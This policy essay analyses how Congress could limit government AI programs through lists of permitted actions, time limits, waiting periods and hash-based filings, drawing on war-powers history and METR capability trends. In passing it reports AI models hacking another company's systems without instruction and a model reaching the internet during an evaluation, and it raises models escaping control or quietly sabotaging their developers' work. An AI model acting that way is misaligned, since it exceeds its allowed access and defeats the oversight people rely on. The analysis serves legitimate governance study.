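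Trump's June memorandum gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter what would protect service members and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The definitions needed work. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, and questions whether those categories are precise enough for new platforms that use AI in new ways.

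### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to impose a list. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating over the use of its Claude models on classified systems. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The talks broke down in February, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems almost immediately. The administration moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defense work, and then defended the move in federal court.

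The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which the armed forces depend, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against that policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people took this as a response to Anthropic. Yet the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos at the time, and Breaking Defense pointed out that the memorandum allowed a waiver for such cases. Agency heads report each waiver to two White House advisers but are not required to tell Congress.

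The Pentagon reasonably objected to Anthropic's terms on the grounds that elected officials should decide how a democracy's armed forces fight, and that a commander cannot rely on a weapon its manufacturer might switch off. This objection supports having Congress write the limits, but Congress had not done so. The "any lawful purpose" standard restrains an agency only as far as the law does, and no statute specifically prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic.

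### A list that a judge would apply

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would limit when the government could block a company's AI model, and its trigger has several parts, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
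- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official may suspend a model.

Anthropic's bill would therefore give the government a short, closed list of emergencies, much as the Javits bill did for the president. Both bills rely on the difficult word "imminent", but under Anthropic's a judge would decide whether the risk was imminent before the government acted. That answers the strongest complaint against the Javits list, that nobody independent would ever apply it.

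The drawback is that the government might fail to stop something dangerous. Mythos alarmed officials because of its hacking ability. To block it under this bill, Commerce would have had to show that a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage was imminent, and the model's ability to hack would not by itself have shown that. AI safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the government had taken its models off the market four months earlier. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but expects the bill's effect to depend on the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof.

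Another House bill has a much wider trigger. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it in July, after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Officials could plausibly say that of almost any frontier model, whether or not anyone was about to misuse it. The two AI bills come close to illustrating both parts of Jonathan Bingham's 1973 warning that a list would be too broad or too narrow.

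Both concern what the government may do to stop a private company's model. Anthropic's bill would have placed a real limit on the executive by protecting companies from an order like the one in June. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies currently has few clear limits. But a court's power to refuse to block a model does not let it control what an agency does with its own model.

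### A short list on the Javits pattern

A list of exceptions constrains the government only if a general rule prohibits acting without Congress's approval. The Constitution provides that rule for war by giving Congress the power to declare it. It has no similar clause for AI, and agencies already act under broad statutes on exports, procurement and industrial production, so Congress would have to enact a rule first. It might prohibit agencies from taking control of a frontier model, training one, or directing a company to train, release or withdraw one, unless a law specifically authorizes the action. Congress could then list the exceptions, as the Javits bill did for war.

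| Emergency | What the executive could do without a new law | Javits counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is stealing a model's weights or is about to | Protect the weights, with no further aim | Rescue of Americans |
| A model has escaped its developer's control or is about to | Halt its training or shut it down | Forestalling an attack |
| An AI-enabled attack on the United States | Stop the attack | Repelling an attack |
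| Any other situation | Nothing until Congress passes a specific law | The fourth clause |

One clause in the list might permit agencies to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. "Protect" could mean posting guards at a data center, but it could also mean moving the weights to a government data center, which would be close to nationalization. Permission to evacuate citizens sounds just as limited, yet the Grenada operation grew from a rescue into an invasion. The clause would therefore have to forbid agencies to run the model they were protecting.

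The requirement that a threat be imminent is also a problem, because foreign spies always want AI models' weights. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urges Washington to treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility, which may well be right. But a permanent danger calls for a permanent program that Congress has authorized. If that danger also satisfied the emergency clause, the clause would always apply.

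A drafter thinking only of stolen files could also miss distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on an existing model's answers without taking its weights. Legislators might hear of troops at a data center, since the company and its staff would notice them. They would be much less likely to hear of copied weights, because copying leaves the original in place.

**Halting a training run** is the least dangerous power to grant, because developers save their progress and can usually resume. The company would also know about the order at once and could complain to Congress or a court. Officials could still abuse the power by stopping one company while its rival continued. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president might favor a company in which he or his family had invested.

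"Escaped its developer's control" is hard to define. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, which most people would call a loss of control. Anthropic then reported that Claude had gone onto the internet during an evaluation, and suggested that Claude probably would not have done so if the prompt had been clear about which systems were off limits, according to CFO Dive. The government's power to shut down a company's main product could depend on whether a misunderstood instruction counts as escape. Future models might also misbehave without escaping, such as by quietly sabotaging the work they do for their developer.

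The larger weakness is that permission to stop a model does not restrain a government that wants to continue. An agency training its own model can always halt it. If that model started to behave dangerously while officials believed they were in a race with China, the law would need to require a halt, which a list of permitted actions does not do.

**Answering an AI-enabled attack.** This clause is the weakest of the four. Hackers now use AI for so many tasks that "AI-enabled" excludes little, and a fraudulent email written by a chatbot might qualify. The clause would also be hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident, which looked like an attack even though the models belonged to an American company and nobody had ordered them to attack anyone. A president who responded on the first evidence could have blamed the wrong party.

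The response might use new capabilities. In 1973 the senators could picture what repelling an attack involved, even if they disagreed about its limits. A drafter in 2026 cannot know what AI agents will be able to do to a foreign network in two years, or whether their operators will be able to call them back. Legislators would also depend on the executive for evidence of the attack, the attacker's identity and an account of what American agents did in response. The clause would be safer if it covered only defensive work on the victim's own systems and left retaliation to existing law on the use of force.

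**Everything else.** The final clause has the main strength of the Javits bill, which is that anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law. It would need the same protection against implied approval. Money for data centers should not count as permission to train a model in them. Neither should the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how administrations of both parties have used the law to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

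The clause would also have to avoid gaps like the one Thomas Eagleton found in the Javits bill, which left out civilians. A law restricting only agencies would encourage them to use companies, and one restricting only orders would encourage requests. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that the company said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. A sensible statute would require officials to put such requests in writing and send a copy to Congress.

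Even so, legislators might not learn that an agency had done something that needed a law, because officials could train or run a model in a classified facility for months without telling them. LawAI, a legal research group, has called for greater visibility into how AI companies use their models internally, mandatory incident reports, and powers to investigate. The case for inspecting the government's own use is at least as strong. Congress could give cleared staff the right to enter facilities and read usage records, because the executive could easily ignore the list if Congress relied on it to report its own breaches.

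### Acts that nobody can undo

The best argument for a list is that it can forbid an act before it happens, which matters most when the act cannot be reversed. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, copies can spread worldwide, and Congress cannot retrieve them. An AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons could make an irreversible mistake within minutes.

In an unsuccessful 1972 amendment, J. William Fulbright applied this reasoning to the first use of nuclear weapons. An AI statute could likewise prohibit a few acts even in the listed emergencies, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model or removing human beings from nuclear launch decisions. The 2024 framework already prohibited the latter, so such a rule is not too difficult to write.

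These prohibitions would also avoid most disputes about imminence. Officials can argue for months about whether an attack was coming, but it is much easier to establish whether a file left a secure facility or a person gave the launch order. The prohibitions could delay help to an ally under attack that urgently needed a model's weights, if Congress was slow to agree. That delay seems tolerable, because such cases should be rare and the harm from a wrong decision would be permanent.

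A closed list of permitted actions has another advantage over a list of banned ones, at least while AI is improving so quickly. The 2024 framework allowed any use that it did not prohibit or restrict. Under the Javits pattern, an agency needs approval by default to use a capability that nobody foresaw, so the drafters can write the rule while knowing very little about future models. Agencies would sometimes have to wait for permission to do something harmless, which could become a serious burden if the general rule covered routine office software as well as frontier models.

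Courts might also enforce such a list more readily than they enforce limits on war powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even though he said the army needed the steel for the Korean War. The companies could sue because they had lost control of their property. An AI company facing an unauthorized takeover or shutdown would have the same kind of injury, which members of Congress usually lack when they sue over a war.

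But a company that welcomed a secret government contract would have no reason to sue, and an agency that built its own model would not need a company at all. In those cases, the engineers, lawyers and contract officers whose help the program needed would be the people most likely to stop a breach. A written prohibition would give them a reason to refuse and, if Congress protected whistleblowers, something definite to report. Officials may still carry out a forbidden operation when they think it is right, as Gerald Ford did when he evacuated Saigon. But they would probably find it harder to justify giving an AI nuclear launch authority than rescuing people from a falling city.

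## Could a time limit constrain a government AI program?

A time limit suits AI better than a list of permitted actions in one respect, because its drafters don't have to predict what future models will be able to do. They still have to choose a number of days, and AI capabilities can change faster than military ones. American forces were flying much the same aircraft 60 days into the Libya operation as on the first day, but after 60 days a government AI program might have a better model than the one Congress had heard about.

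### How much can change in sixty days?

The research group METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a human expert needs, and most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In January METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 197 days over the whole period studied.

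If growth stays steady, the horizon multiplies by 2^(T/D) over a limit of T days, where D is the doubling time in days. With a doubling time of 120 days, a 60-day limit is half the doubling time, so the horizon grows by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. METR's figure of 131 days gives nearly the same result. If a program's best model could handle ten-hour tasks at the start of the limit, its best model at the end would be able to handle 14-hour tasks.

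Progress may be faster now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a later METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that speed-up carried over fully to the time horizon, 131 days would shrink to about 65. The table shows how many times longer the horizon would be at each rate.

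| Time allowed | Doubling every 197 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 65 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 365 days | 3.6 | 6.9 | 49 |

Growth over 60 days is fairly modest at the two slower rates and less than a doubling even at the fastest. The last row should worry a drafter more, because a program that Congress approved for a year could end it with a model whose horizon was seven times as long, or almost fifty times at the fastest rate. An approval for AI would go out of date much sooner than the 2001 authorization for war did.

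These figures are rough because the formula treats growth as smooth. New models arrive one at a time, so a program might go 60 days without improving and then improve sharply overnight. The time horizon is also a poor guide to how much work AI can take over. METR (2026) warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs less help will probably fail in more complicated ways.

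*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly solid, since allowing for errors in the human times changed it by less than 10 percent in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). However, a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

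### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was slowing down. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which means getting models to act as people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to other projects, including alignment.

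The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the next day that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic had delayed one training run but had not stopped its research, so it could presumably start the run in January with better methods.

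Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable. This wait is a third as long as the training delay, but Lifland expects it to matter more if the company keeps it up. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait recurs with each model, at the point where that model would begin to speed up work on the next one.

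For legislation, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly behind the newest one.

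Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation of Lifland's. Nobody can yet check how well that model describes AI that speeds up AI research, and "two to three days" is surely too precise. The comparison between the two measures is easier to believe because it depends less on the exact numbers. Stopping one training run for 42 days may matter less than keeping new models out of research for 14 days. If Congress ordered an agency to stop training after 60 days but let it keep using its models for research, the order might do little more than delay the program.

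### A wait before or a limit after

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets an operation begin and then requires it to end, whereas Amodei's waiting period delays a use of AI until a set number of days have passed. The delay is an advantage when an activity is hard to reverse, because the testing happens before it begins.

Under a waiting period, the action goes ahead if nobody objects in time, which is the default Ralph Regula wanted for war in 1973. Amodei would let "a qualified agency" lengthen the wait substantially. That agency is an outsider with no stake in the result when a company has built the model, but if the government built it, the agency would work for the same president who wanted to use it.

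Congress could object during the waiting period, but to stop the program it would need to pass a law, which the president could veto. To have control, Congress would have to keep the use forbidden after the waiting period until both chambers approved it.

### What would start the clock?

Presidents have disputed whether a war counted as hostilities even when American planes were bombing another country. Outsiders have less evidence about an AI program, because an agency can secretly start a training run or put a finished model to a new use.

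Computing power is the simplest trigger to write down. The clock could start when a training run passed a set amount of computation, and a numerical threshold leaves little room for legal dispute. The largest runs also need many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide completely. However, an agency could stay under the threshold by dividing the work into smaller runs, and as methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less computation. The threshold would also miss an agency that took a finished model from a company. Lifland prefers a cap on the total computing power used for AI research, which would cover experiments as well as the final run.

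Congress could instead start the clock when a model reached a certain score on a test. This is closer to what legislators care about, but testers are struggling to keep up. Evaluating a model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, and since May METR has warned that its results above 16 hours are unreliable. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An agency that wanted more time could also put off the test. The War Powers Resolution dealt with late reports by counting from the day a report was due, and an AI law could set a due date for tests in the same way.

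A third possibility is to start the count with a filing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a model's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the model's exact weights without revealing them. The developer could then use that version of the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.

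This gives the developer a reason to report, which the War Powers Resolution failed to give the president. A president's report could start the countdown to the end of his own operation. Here, filing a hash starts the countdown to permission, so each day the developer waits to file delays permission by a day. An agency could still use a model without filing anything, and in a classified facility only an auditor with access to the usage records would be likely to find out.

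Presidents have argued that each new clash in a war is a separate event, and the proposal also addresses a similar argument about AI models. Any change to a model's weights changes its hash, so an agency might claim that every version was new and too minor to count. Under annawang's rule, a whole family of models is covered once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Someone still has to decide what "substantially" means. A developer who wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

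According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the 60 days only when a company releases the new model to the public. He reasons that a company that doesn't trust a model in the hands of the public shouldn't trust it to build its successor. The date of a public release would be hard to dispute. But an agency would never release a classified model, so Patel's rule would permanently forbid using one to build another. Congress might want that result, though the Pentagon would fight it. If Congress instead used public release to start a War Powers-style limit, the clock would never start for a secret program, so the program would never reach its deadline.

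### What would have to stop?

Withdrawing troops ends their part in the fighting, but an agency that stops training a model keeps whatever it has trained so far. If training finished on day 50, an order to stop on day 60 would have no effect, much as the 60-day limit does not constrain an invasion that is over in a week.

The law would therefore have to specify whether the agency must also stop running the model. Even if the agency stopped, the weights would remain on a disk, and officials could restart the model in minutes. Deleting the weights would be more final, but legislators might hesitate to destroy something that had cost billions of dollars and that the country might soon need. They could instead require the agency to hand the weights to a custodian outside the executive branch, who would return them if Congress approved. The custodian could use the hash to confirm that it had received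 the right file, but not that it had received the only copy.

By the deadline, a model may also have written software, found weaknesses in foreign networks or produced training data for another model. An agency could give up the weights on day 60 and keep most of the benefit. The rule would be easier to enforce if it barred the model from some kinds of work from the start, particularly building its successor, because it is very hard to separate a finished model from the research that went into it.

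### Shorter renewals and rising majorities

A long approval goes out of date quickly, so an obvious fix is to make Congress renew it often. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposes such a scheme for emergencies after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for at most two weeks if it isn't. A majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each later extension would last two months and need a larger majority.

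The table applies the scheme to an AI program, with a first extension of two months and METR's doubling time of 131 days.

| Days | Vote needed | Time horizon at the end, compared with the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | None | About the same |
| 8–67 | Majority | 1.4 times |
| 68–127 | 60 percent | 2.0 times |
| 128–187 | 70 percent | 2.7 times |
| After 187 | 80 percent, every two months | Still growing |

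Ackerman had several reasons for raising the required majority. A president who knows he will soon need the other party's votes should use his powers more carefully. Members who supported the emergency at first can later say that they have voted for it twice and that this is enough. And few emergencies keep the support of 80 percent of a legislature for long, so most would end without anyone having to prove that the danger had passed.

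South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. Parliament can declare and first extend an emergency by a simple majority, but needs 60 percent for each further extension of up to three months. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have met the requirement alone. He thought the device would be reliable only if the required majority kept rising. He also thought Poland was too strict in allowing only one 60-day extension after the first 90 days, whatever was happening in the country, and he called such a gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness".

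The scheme suits an AI program less well than a terrorist emergency. An emergency ought to fade, but a program might be as necessary in its third year as in its first month, and once renewal required 80 percent, 21 senators could end it. It makes more sense to require rising majorities only for emergency authority, and to base a permanent program on an ordinary law that Congress had debated properly. A later Congress could also set the scheme aside by passing another statute, since Ackerman had in mind a framework statute for the United States.

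In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, a response to Ackerman's later book on the subject, the legal scholar Vermeule (2006) argued that the problem Ackerman described rules out his solution. If frightened politicians can't be trusted with emergency powers, it is unclear why they would adopt strict limits on those powers and keep to them. The best answer is probably to pass the limits in a calm period, but Congress passed the War Powers Resolution during a fight with a president and might not have managed it otherwise.

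Ackerman's rules on information may be more useful for AI than his percentages. Legislators who know a program only from official briefings can hardly judge whether it should continue, however often they vote. Ackerman would give the opposition a majority of seats on the oversight committees and give the committees immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to their colleagues before each vote, in secret if necessary. In the United States, the opposition would be the party that does not hold the presidency, even when that party controls Congress.

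### Money, forbidden acts and a combined design

An automatic funding cutoff, like the one three senators proposed in 2021 for wars, would give the deadline some force. It would work best against training, which needs chips, electricity and specialists for months. It would work less well against a finished model, because running one for a few important tasks costs much less, and a friendly company might do it for free. A statute would therefore have to ban donated computing power as well as spending.

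Deadlines and cutoffs don't help with an act that takes minutes and can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. This is a reason to combine a time limit with a short list of forbidden acts. Ackerman similarly thought that written limits on a president's emergency powers were useful only alongside repeated votes in the legislature, because "lawyers are cheap" and can stretch any text. A stretched reading becomes harder to defend each time the president has to return for another vote.

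A law that combined these devices might work as follows:

1. An agency files the hash of each new frontier model with an auditor who answers to Congress. Until Congress approves the model, the agency may only test it for safety.
2. In an emergency, the agency may use one named model at once, for that emergency only, for 14 days.
3. On the fifteenth day the use stops, the money stops and the auditor takes custody of the weights, unless both chambers have voted for an extension. Later extensions need larger majorities.
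4. Even during an emergency, the agency may not publish the weights, give the model authority over nuclear launches or use it to build a successor.
5. An approval covers the named model. A substantially more capable one needs a new filing and a new vote.

The last rule ties renewal to growth in capability as well as to the calendar. If "substantially more capable" meant a doubling of the time horizon, Congress would vote about three times a year at the rate of progress METR estimates, and five or six times if progress were twice as fast. Congress could hold that many votes, since the Senate voted fifteen times on ending the Iran war in 2026.

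The second rule depends on what counts as an emergency, which raises the same problem as "imminent". Ackerman insisted on an actual attack, because security services always have some top-secret report of a coming danger. An AI law could likewise require an event that outsiders can see, such as an attack that has already shut down hospitals. This would sometimes make the government wait for harm that it might have prevented. The proposal by annawang has a narrower exception. It lets the auditor release one version of a model to deal with a specific incident, but a standards or legislative body must then confirm or revoke the decision.

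### Routine renewal and foreign rivals

Legislators may get used to renewing a short limit. Ackerman points out that Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration lasts a year at most, but a simple majority can renew it indefinitely. The check is even weaker in the United States, where a president can renew an emergency under the National Emergencies Act without any vote. Since the *Chadha* decision of 1983, simple majorities in both chambers have been unable to end an emergency over a veto. Weitzman (2021) examines the problem through the emergency that Donald Trump declared at the southern border in 2019.

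Requiring a larger majority for each renewal answers part of this objection, since a governing party can't renew by habit once it needs opposition votes. Even a routine vote puts members on record and gives critics a date to prepare for. But votes would become routine much more easily if members knew little about the program, so frequent renewals without access to the records could be worse than one well-informed debate a year.

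The more serious objection is that a deadline might halt an American program while a rival's continued. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still thinks there is room to slow down because, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that a waiting period is worthwhile, but thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China would probably be necessary.

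The size of a country's lead limits how long it can wait alone. If a 60-day wait delays the most important capabilities by two to five months, it would erase a one-month lead. A 14-day wait would put the lead at much less risk. A deadline for approval causes no delay if Congress votes before it expires, and legislators who believed the country was about to lose a race would have strong reason to do so.

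Speed does not always protect a lead. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to improve the security of its weights. A government that skipped that work to finish six weeks sooner could lose far more of its lead than that if a rival stole the finished model.
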